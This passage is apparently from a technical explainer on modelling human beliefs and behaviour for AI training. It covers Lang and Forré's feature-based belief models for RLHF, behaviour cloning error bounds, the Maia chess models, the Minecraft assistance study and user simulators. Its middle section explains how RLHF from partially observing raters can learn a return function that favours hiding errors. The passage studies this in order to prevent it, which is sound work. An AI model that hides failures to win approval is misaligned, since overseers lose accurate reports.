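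The more basic objection is that people don't assign probabilities to complete histories of an environment. Someone reading a log may wonder whether the installation failed without considering every sequence of states the computer's memory could have gone through. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

### Four parts of a belief model

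Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. Their human belief model has four parts:

- The *feature set* is the list of properties of a trajectory that the person cares about.
- The *ontology* $\lambda$ gives the true strength $\lambda_i(\xi)$ of each feature $i$ in each trajectory $\xi$.
- The *feature belief function* $\epsilon$ gives the strength $\epsilon_i(o)$ that the person believes each feature has, after seeing $o$.
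- The set $V$ contains the possible weightings $w$, where $w_i$ is how much the person values feature $i$. Sums and multiples of weightings in $V$ must also be in $V$.

The true return and the person's rating are both weighted sums:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, w_i \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, w_i$$

Both formulas use the same weights $w$, so a learner can work out $w$ from the ratings and the person's beliefs, then use it with the true features. The belief matrix is a special case in which each possible step is a feature and its believed strength is the expected number of times it occurred.

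For example, a writer wants to know what kind of story a child called Alice enjoys. The writer knows that only four features of a story matter to children and shows Alice four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

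Stories 2 and 4 give two equations, $w_2 + w_4 = 1$ and $3w_2 + 2w_4 = 4$, so Alice values non-linear plots at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much Alice will like any story whose features the writer knows.

The hard part is choosing the features, because a belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values it helps to infer. A model with a single feature called "goodness" can represent anyone's values, but the modeller would already need to know the return function to specify how much goodness each trajectory contains.

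### What the ratings leave open

Without story 3, none of the ratings depends on scariness, so the writer could give it any weight and still match the other three. The writer could determine the weight with outside knowledge, for instance that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons just as strongly. This restricts $V$ to weightings with $w_3 = -w_4$, so scariness must be worth 1.

Let $\Lambda$ be the table of true feature strengths, with one row per trajectory, and $E$ the table of believed strengths, with one row per observation. Then $G = \Lambda w$ and $G_O = Ew$. Suppose that some change $v$ in the weights satisfies $Ev = 0$. A person with weights $w + v$ would give the same ratings as a person with weights $w$, although their returns differ by $\Lambda v$. The *ambiguity* is the set of all such differences:

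$$\text{Amb} = \{\Lambda v : v \in V,\; Ev = 0\}$$

A belief model is *complete* if this set contains only zero, meaning that any change in the weights that preserves all the ratings also preserves all the returns. A model is guaranteed to be complete when the features of every trajectory are a weighted combination of the features the person believed present in various observations. If $\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o z_o\, \epsilon(o)$ for some numbers $z_o$, then $G(\xi) = \sum_o z_o\, G_O(o)$, and the learner can calculate the return from the ratings.

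Completeness does not require the person to understand everything. In another example from Lang and Forré, a reviewer rates programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly.

Suppose the reviewer values a valid program at 2 and a vulnerability at −10. They rate one valid program 2 because they miss its vulnerability, and an equally valid program −8 because they notice its vulnerability. The learner can work out the correct weight of −10 from the difference and then penalise the first program too. This works only if the learner knows which vulnerability the reviewer noticed.

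### Covering the true model

In practice, nobody has a list of all the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a different model would do. Write the person's true belief model without hats and the modeller's substitute with hats. The substitute *covers* the true model if, for every $w$ in $V$, there is a $\hat w$ in $\hat V$ with

$$\hat\Lambda \hat w = \Lambda w \quad \text{and} \quad \hat E \hat w = E w$$

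Whatever the person's values are, the substitute can produce both the right returns and the right ratings with a single set of weights.

A covering model that is also complete recovers the true return function. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the substitute covers the true model, some weights $\hat w^*$ give both the person's ratings and the true returns, so $\hat E \hat w^* = G_O$ and $\hat\Lambda \hat w^* = G$.
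2. The learner doesn't know $\hat w^*$. It looks for any weights $\hat w$ in $\hat V$ that match the ratings, and may find different ones.
3. Both sets of weights give the same ratings, so $\hat E(\hat w - \hat w^*) = 0$. Because the substitute is complete, $\hat\Lambda(\hat w - \hat w^*)$ is also 0, and the learner's return function $\hat\Lambda \hat w$ equals $G$.

The learner never has to discover the person's own features. However, a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true model. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the person's model, but it also allows more weightings, some of which may fit the ratings but give the wrong returns.

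Coverage is easier to check with a *linear translation*, a matrix $\Psi$ that converts the substitute's features into the person's. It has to work for the true features and for the believed ones:

$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi\hat\epsilon(o) = \epsilon(o)$$

If such a matrix exists and $\hat V$ contains the weights $\hat w = \Psi^{\top} w$, then these weights satisfy the coverage requirement. They give the true return, since $\hat w \cdot \hat\lambda(\xi) = w \cdot \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = w \cdot \lambda(\xi)$, and the same calculation shows that they give the right rating. The modeller only needs to know that $\Psi$ exists.

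### The view from below

Lang and Forré's judge doesn't care about the grid's orientation, and so distinguishes only three kinds of press: on the button, beside it and diagonally opposite it. The modeller doesn't know this and counts presses separately in each of the 16 states. Adding up the modeller's counts for each kind of press, for example over the eight states in which the hand is beside the button, gives the judge's counts. This operation is linear and works for both true counts and the judge's expected counts, so the modeller's features can cover the judge's.

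Suppose the modeller knows that only presses can earn a reward, and that states which differ by a rotation or reflection earn the same. This leaves three unknown weights. The judge sees only columns, but knows that the hand starts diagonally opposite the button. Three observations are then enough:

| What the judge sees | Expected diagonal presses | Expected presses beside the button | Expected presses on the button | Rating |
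|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three presses, hand and button in different columns | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No visible change, then two presses in different columns | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| No visible change, then the hand enters the button's column, then a press | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first rating shows that diagonal presses are worth 0. Given that, the second shows that presses beside the button are also worth 0, and the third shows that a press on the button is worth 1. The judge may be unsure what happened in two of the three cases, but the ratings still determine the return function exactly. Standard RLHF would instead give a return of 1/3 to every trajectory that looks like the last row, whether or not the hand reached the button.

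If the modeller allows a different reward for a press in each of the 16 states, the model also covers the judge's, because it can represent everything the symmetric one can, but it isn't complete. For example, one state has the hand at the bottom left and the button at the bottom right, and its mirror image has both in the top row. The two look the same from below, so the judge always expects equally many presses in each. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in the first state and subtracting 1 in the second therefore cancels out in every rating.

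They don't cancel out for a policy. If the hand starts at the top left and the button is at the bottom right, the altered reward function gives 2 for moving down and pressing twice, and at most 1 for any trajectory that ends with a press on the button. A policy trained on it would stop one square short of the button and press there, for a true return of 0, and no amount of feedback from this judge would correct the mistake.

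The symmetry assumption removes this ambiguity, but the modeller can't fully check it from the ratings. If the person cared which row the hand was in, perhaps because the top row is next to a hot stove, their ratings wouldn't show it, because they judge from below and can't see the rows. A preference for one column would show up, because they can see the columns. The modeller therefore needs some other reason to believe that the rows are equivalent.

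### Using a neural network's internal features

For tasks such as reviewing software, nobody can list the right features or calculate what people believe about them. Lang and Forré propose to take both the features and the beliefs from a foundation model, such as a language model, which is a large neural network trained on very varied data. When the network processes a text, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and they would treat each activation as a feature.

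It needs two versions of the network. One, $\hat\lambda$, reads the full trajectory and should represent what really happened. The other, $\hat\epsilon$, reads what the person saw and should represent what the person believes happened. The procedure is then:

1. Run $\hat\epsilon$ on each observation that the person has rated and record the activations.
2. Find weights $\hat w$ for which the weighted sum $\hat w \cdot \hat\epsilon(o)$ matches the ratings. This weighted sum is called a *linear probe*.
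3. Attach the same probe to the other version, so that the return of a full trajectory is $\hat w \cdot \hat\lambda(\xi)$.
4. Train a policy to maximise this return.

The tables $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat E$ are as large as before, with a row for every possible trajectory or observation. But the computer runs the network to get a row when it needs one, instead of writing out the tables, and it only has to learn the probe. With 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,096 numbers, however many states the environment has.

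In the simplest version, the two networks differ only in their input. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what the person saw. In standard RLHF, the reward model may receive the full record of what the assistant did while the person reads only the log, and so it learns to associate the person's approval with an error the person could not see.

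If people compare observations instead of rating them, the procedure has less theoretical support, because comparisons determine the ratings only up to an added constant. This does no harm if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, as they do when the features count the steps of a fixed-length episode. Activations don't add up to a fixed total, so a constant error in the ratings can become a different error for each trajectory. Lang and Forré leave open how much this matters in practice.

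### Does the network contain the right features?

The proposal works only if the person's features are weighted sums of activations. A good deal of evidence supports something like this. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations down into simpler parts, often produce features that people can recognise. According to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have also trained linear probes that predict whether a language model will answer correctly.

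This evidence supports an approximate translation, whereas the proof assumes an exact one. Most sparse autoencoders also set weak signals to zero after the linear step, so the features they find are not purely weighted sums. The network must also be very capable. For example, if a person cares whether a program is secure, the network's activations must reveal every vulnerability that matters, including those no person has found.

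The person's values must also be a weighted sum of features. A weighted sum of "scary" and "moral" can't represent someone who likes scary stories and likes moral lessons but dislikes the two together. Adding "scary and moral" as a further feature solves this in principle, but the network then has to represent the combination linearly too. Lang and Forré suggest trying more flexible probes, which their theory does not yet cover.

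Completeness is also hard to achieve. If trajectories can vary the activations in all 4,096 directions, the person has to rate at least 4,096 sufficiently different observations to determine the probe. With fewer, many probes fit the ratings equally well, and the one that training produces may be wrong for full trajectories. More ratings don't help with a flaw that the person never recognises in any observation. The person's belief model is then incomplete, and a covering model is at least as ambiguous, so no network can make up for it.

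### Can it reproduce a person's blind spots?

The most doubtful assumption is that $\hat\epsilon$ misses what the person misses. Suppose the reviewer misses the vulnerability in one program and rates it at 2, but notices the vulnerability in another and rates it at −8. If the network detects both vulnerabilities, the two programs have the same features but very different ratings. With the value of a valid program fixed at 2, the best fit is a rating of −3 for both, which makes the weight of a vulnerability −5 instead of −10. The more vulnerabilities the reviewer misses, the closer the inferred weight gets to zero.

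Lang and Forré consider three ways to construct $\hat\epsilon$. The safest is to choose tasks where the person lacks information but not skill, and use the same network for both purposes. For example, an expert learns no more than a beginner from a log with no message about CUDA. Even then, the network and the person have to infer the same thing from the missing message. Suppose the judge thinks a hidden failure has a probability of 0.5 and gives the log −2, but the network's activations correspond to a probability of 0.9. If the driver is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $x$, the learner solves $1 + 0.9x = -2$ and gets about −3.3, when the true value is −6. A logged failure is worth −5, so the learned return function favours hiding errors.

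For tasks that also require skill, one could instruct the network to think about its input like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so. Language models can write like the people they imitate, but their activations may still contain information those people don't have. Lang and Forré point to experiments in which probes could sometimes detect whether a statement was true even though the model's output was false. This is encouraging for $\hat\lambda$, which should represent the truth, but a bad sign for $\hat\epsilon$, which should not. As counterevidence, they mention Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, whose activations help predict people's brain activity.

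The last option is to use a copy of the network from earlier in its training, when it was less capable. But a weaker network doesn't necessarily make a person's mistakes. It might recognise an obscure security flaw from its training data and overlook an error in a simple calculation, while a human reviewer does the opposite. The probe is also carried over unchanged from $\hat\epsilon$ to $\hat\lambda$, so the same translation has to work for both. If training has changed what the activations represent, a probe fitted to the early copy will measure something else in the final one. Further training to imitate people could cause the same problem.

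Lang and Forré report no experiments but describe how others could test their proposal. In a small environment with a simulated judge, researchers would know the true features and beliefs, could calculate the ambiguity in advance, and could compare the result with standard RLHF. To test for blind spots, they could train a sparse autoencoder on the unrestricted network and apply it to $\hat\epsilon$. If the feature for "vulnerability" activates on programs that human reviewers consider safe, $\hat\epsilon$ does not reflect the reviewers' beliefs.

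The method can be useful even if the network doesn't reproduce every mistake people make. Lang and Forré suggest fitting the probe only to cases where $\hat\epsilon$ models the person's beliefs correctly. These include cases the person understands fully, which other researchers already use to train reward models, and cases where the person is wrong in a way the network can predict. Finding these cases requires asking people what they believe they saw, as well as how much they liked it.

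## Learning human behaviour with neural networks

With enough recordings of what people do, a modeller can leave out both the planning rule and the account of beliefs, and train a neural network to predict actions directly. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from recorded pairs of situation and action. The network receives a description of the state, and of the goal if the recordings include it, and gives every action a probability $\hat P(a \mid s, g)$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy*

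$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \hat P(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the action the person took in the $i$-th of $N$ recorded situations. A network that always gave the person's action a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would score 0.

A table stores a person's behaviour separately for each state, so observing them in one state doesn't inform predictions in any other. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so learning from an action in one state also changes its predictions in others. For example, a chess network trained on millions of games in which players recapture after losing a piece will predict recaptures in positions that nobody has played. This works as long as people behave similarly in states that the network processes similarly. That assumption is hard to check because it is implicit in the network's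 design and training data.

Like a table, a cloned network is only useful for inferring goals if the recordings include people's goals. In chess this is easy, because nearly all players want to win. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues knew the goals because they had told people what to build.

### Small errors over a long episode

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an argument for why the errors of a cloned policy accumulate. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and, after its first mistake, cannot recover for the rest of an episode of $H$ steps. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, the policy loses $H - t + 1$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it loses 2.0 steps on average in an episode of 20 and 7.2 steps in an episode of 40. When mistakes are rare, the loss therefore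 grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of examples it was trained on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this assumption fails in imitation learning, because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. After a wrong move, the network is often in a state that few recordings cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

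How much a network's prediction errors compound depends on how the model is used. When an observer uses it to interpret a person's recorded actions, each prediction starts from a state the person actually reached, so the errors don't build on each other. They do build when a developer has the network act in the person's place for a whole episode, for instance to train an assistant.

A common remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this reduces the bound on the loss from about $|S|H^2/N$ to about $\mu |S| H/N$. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the amount of data, and $\mu$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With 20 steps and a $\mu$ of 2, the new bound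 is ten times smaller. If nobody can undo a mistake, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that asking the expert does not help in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also notes that most experiments in favour of asking the expert did not separate the effect of asking from the effect of the loss function used in training.

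Both bounds depend on the number of states because they don't assume that behaviour in one state reveals anything about behaviour in another. Neural networks often generalise much better than these bounds imply, but without a guarantee.

### Maia and the chess players it imitates

Chess has far more positions than anyone could list, but also a huge supply of recorded games. In 2020, people played over a million games a day on Lichess, a free online platform. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used its records to train Maia, a set of nine networks that predict a player's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average Lichess rating was 1525. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself,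 but Maia learned only from human games.

The researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions per band. They left out the first five moves by each player, which people often memorise, and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| Trained on players rated | Most accurate for players rated | Moves predicted there |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
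| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Chess programs that look for the best move predicted human moves less accurately. Stockfish, one of the strongest, matched 33 to 41 per cent of moves, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46 per cent. Developers often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. But the weakened versions did not play like weak players, since every version still predicted strong players' moves best. A model can therefore win as often as a person does without making the same moves.

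### Search that stays close to people

AlphaZero chooses its moves with tree search, which tries out possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten rounds of search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search reveals consequences that human players overlook, so it lowers the probability Maia gives to natural-looking mistakes.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the damage depends on how easily the search can override the cloned network. Their approach, piKL, works like this in chess:

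1. The cloned network gives each move $a$ in the current position $s$ a probability $\tau(s,a)$.
2. The program simulates a line of play. At each position along the line, it picks the move with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$
where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the move so far and $N(s,a)$ is how often the program has tried it.
3. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates $Q$ for every move on the line.
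4. After 50 simulations, the predicted probability of a move is the share of simulations that began with it.

The first term favours moves that turned out well, and the second favours moves that people often play but the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. With a very large $c$, the prediction matches the cloned network's, and with a very small one, it is the move that scored best in the search.

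| Players | Maia without search | $c = 5$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search made Maia worse only when it had too much influence. The right amount improved Maia's predictions, most of all for strong players' moves, perhaps because strong players calculate further ahead themselves.

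Jacob and colleagues also give a version for games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. It penalises the policy for moving away from the cloned one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a single decision with known values $Q$ the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(s,a)\, \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with the cloned policy as its starting point, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In the two-by-two grid, the person diagonally opposite the button went right with probability 0.60, down with 0.32, and made a useless move with 0.08. When three steps remain, going right or down is worth 1 and any other action is worth 0. If $\lambda$ is 1, the formula gives 0.63 for right, 0.34 for down and 0.03 for the useless moves. It keeps the person's habit of going right first, which the plain Boltzmann rule misses, but removes more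 than half of the useless moves. If those moves are typical of the person, the cloned policy predicts the next action better.

### Newer chess models

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. Trained on 169 million games, it correctly predicted 53.3 per cent of moves on average across three skill groups, about two percentage points more than the best single Maia network. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the separate Maia networks. This consistency matters if the model has to represent a person who is improving.

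Maia-2 uses only the current position. Tang and colleagues expected a game's history to have little effect on the next move, since the rules make almost all of it irrelevant to what is best. However, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that accuracy rose substantially when their model, Maia-3, was also given the seven previous positions, though extending the history to 31 positions brought no further gain. People follow plans, and their recent moves reveal those plans. Monroe and colleagues compared the main models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

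| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie (2025), a language-style model that reads the list of moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Accuracy still depends on the player's skill. *Matilda* (2026) tested Maia-3 on slower games and found that it predicted 52 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 61 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58 per cent by the very best.

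None of these models uses the players' clocks. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) adds the players' remaining time and the pace of their recent moves to Maia-3's design. On positions chosen by the Maia-3 developers' criteria, the new model predicted 57.9 per cent of moves and Maia-3 57.5 per cent. When players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, the gap grew to 4.9 points. The new model lost 4.3 of those points when Dziwniel and Lu gave it clock readings from random other positions, so most of its advantage came from using the clock. Maia-3's training data exclude moments when players are this short of time, which could also explain part of the gap.

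In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained two otherwise matching networks on the same games but gave only one the clock. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4 per cent, and the one without it on 9.5 per cent. When the researchers changed the first network's clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent on the same positions. A network that doesn't receive the clock has to average over hurried and unhurried players, however many games it is trained on. *Otter* (2026), another chess model, also improved with more context, from 47.6 per cent with the position alone to 55.2 per cent with history and time.

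No model will predict close to 100 per cent of a player's moves, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Knowing who is playing has so far helped little. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on individual players, but this raised average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent. The paper attributes the small gain partly to the limits of accuracy as a measure, since two players can make mostly the same moves and still have different styles.

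Another approach gives the learner concepts from chess textbooks. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes each position by the progress of strategies such as controlling the centre or castling early, instead of by where the pieces stand. It reports a 25 per cent improvement over Maia with much simpler learning methods. But it covers only the openings of intermediate players, which follow textbook advice unusually closely, and an expert has to write the strategies first.

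### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

In chess, the network only has to learn how people pursue one goal. The building game that Laidlaw and colleagues used to train an assistant has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different structure. The world is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air, so there are 10¹¹⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks before counting the players' positions. No computer could store a table with an entry for each. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The reward is 1 for each correct block placed or wrong block removed, and −1 for the reverse.

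The recordings consist of 18 episodes by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The house to be built appeared as a transparent blueprint on the builder's screen. In nine episodes the builder worked alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward by trial and error and never saw the recordings. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a setting that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three were trained by behaviour cloning, one on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on both. The last three added piKL's search to the cloned models. The table shows each model's cross-entropy on the recorded actions and how much of a house it built when working alone.

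| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all episodes | **1.89** | **1.99** | 17% | 41% | 71% |
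| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| *People* | | | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15 per cent for the action the person took, which is good with so many actions to choose from. PPO's 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000. Treating all 20,000 actions as equally likely would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicts people's actions worse than a uniform guess. One likely reason is that the blocks can be placed in very many equally good orders, and a policy trained for reward can settle on one of them and give the others almost no probability.

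### Models with memory

Real builders' actions depended on more than the state and the goal, although the formal definition of an assistance game allows the person's policy to depend only on these, and an optimal policy needs nothing more. The best cloned model has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode from step to step, and it also receives the person's previous action. Without the recurrent part, its cross-entropy on solo builders rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and without the previous action it rose to 2.40.

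Laidlaw and colleagues suggest two reasons why memory helps. First, a person's next action can depend on what they have been doing, just as a chess player's next move can depend on a plan. Second, memory lets a single network represent several kinds of people, because the first minutes of an episode show whether the builder is skilled or clumsy. A table would need a separate row for every history to do the same.

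However, memory did not make the simulated builder faster. The versions without the recurrent part or the previous action built 43 and 44 per cent of a house in ten minutes, slightly more than the full model's 41 per cent.

### Why the best predictor did not train the assistant

The model cloned from all episodes predicts people's next actions best, but in ten minutes it builds only half as much as they do. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. The recordings show competent people carrying out sensible plans, so after misplacing a few blocks, the model soon reaches a situation the recordings don't cover. The assistant trains on whole simulated episodes, so with this model as its partner, it would learn to help someone who works much more slowly than a real person.

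The piKL model built from all the data is slightly less accurate, at 1.98 instead of 1.89, but builds at nearly human speed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. The researchers therefore chose the piKL model built from all the data.

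piKL matches human speed partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its constant $c$ to do so while keeping the cross-entropy fairly low. They set $c$ to 30. With $c$ at 50, the model had a cross-entropy of 1.91 but built only 65 per cent of a house in ten minutes. With $c$ at 10, it built 82 per cent but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. Unlike in chess, search did not improve the prediction of single actions at any of these settings.

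They also had to correct the zero probabilities that search gives to actions it never tries. A single such action in the recordings makes the cross-entropy infinite. It would also make Bayes' rule permanently exclude the true goal, as zeros in a table based on too few observations do. They replaced the raw counts with an approximation of what an endless search would produce, which gives every action some probability.

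### The assistant meets real people

The assistant can't see the blueprint. AssistanceZero, the algorithm that trains it, uses a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then plans from these predictions with tree search. With the chosen human model as its partner, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's block placements and removals from 245 to 179.

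Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation and with a human expert, in varying order. They were not told which helper they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0, with margins of error between 0.3 and 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the similar ones.

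The comparison with imitation was slightly uneven. The imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 episodes simulated with the best cloned model, then copied the expert helper in the nine assisted recordings. More recordings might have improved it, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings.

### What 18 episodes can establish

Eighteen episodes are enough to reject the reward-maximising models, because no plausible choice of builders would close a gap between 1.9 and 12.2. They are much weaker evidence for how the cloned and piKL models rank, since those models' scores differ by at most a few tenths.

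The cloned models' scores suggest that they needed more data. For predicting builders with a helper, training on assisted instead of solo episodes lowered the cross-entropy by 0.09, and adding the solo episodes lowered it by another 0.07. For solo builders, the choice between the two kinds of episodes changed it by only 0.02, but using both lowered it by 0.22. Two standard defences against overfitting made a larger difference. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training lowered the cross-entropy on solo builders from 2.56 to 1.89. Randomly swapping block types, so that a recording of a stone house also serves as one of a wooden house, lowered it from 2.41 to 1.89.

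Five people can't represent the variety of builders either. If one person in ten has a particular habit, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five has it. The network can interpolate between the people in its training data, but it can't be used to estimate how common each type is or identify which types are missing.

The study with 16 new people and unfamiliar houses is the best evidence that the human model was good enough for its purpose. It does not show that the model was accurate, because an assistant can help in some ways, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the person. Since the participants worked with only one AssistanceZero assistant, the evidence for piKL over plain cloning comes from simulated partners.

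### Situations the recordings don't contain

All the recorded help came from one experienced player, so the data show how people react to that player's habits and mistakes. An assistant in training makes different mistakes, especially at first, and the human model has to respond to half-built structures that no person in the recordings faced.

The cloned part of the model can only extrapolate. The search part can still favour repairing the damage, because removing a wrong block earns a reward wherever the block is. This may be one reason why piKL models trained better assistants. But piKL's search plans as if the other player will do nothing, and real people with a helper probably wait, divide the work or watch what the helper does. The figures fit this explanation, since piKL's cross-entropy is higher for people with a helper than for people alone, and the difference grows as $c$ falls and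 search gains influence. It is 0.17 with $c$ at 50, 0.22 at 30 and 0.33 at 10.

Such errors can also shape the assistant, since training reinforces whatever works with the human model, including strategies that depend on reactions no real person would have. A low cross-entropy on the old recordings can't rule this out, because the errors occur in states missing from those recordings. The remedy from imitation learning would be to record people working with the current assistant, retrain the human model and then the assistant, and repeat. Each round takes more of people's time, and the new recordings show reactions to an assistant that the next round will replace. For assistants that work through conversation, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using a language model to play the person, and training it further on real chats if necessary.

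## Language models as simulated people

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the person's part in a conversation. What people write next can depend on anything either side has written, so the state is the whole text so far. This makes the states even harder to list than those of a building game. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, a conversation of 200 tokens could go in about 10⁶⁰ ways, so almost every conversation soon reaches a state that nobody has recorded.

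A language model can still give a probability to any message in any conversation. It predicts one token at a time from the text before it, and multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole message. If $o$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is the user's goal and the message $u$ consists of the tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$, then

$$P(u \mid o, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(u_i \mid o, z, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

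This is the human model $P(a \mid s, g)$ again, with the conversation as the state and the message as the action. The modeller writes the user's goal, such as converting a website into a PDF, at the top of the text. An observer could use these probabilities in Bayes' rule to compare possible goals. More often, developers use the simulator to generate messages for training or testing an assistant without a human user.

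### Three ways to simulate a user

The most common method is to ask an ordinary chat model to play a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested a typical prompt, which tells the model to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

A second method adds a persona, a description of a particular kind of user. Suh and colleagues' personas included an impatient user who wants short answers, a user who misspells about one word in five, and a user who asks side questions.

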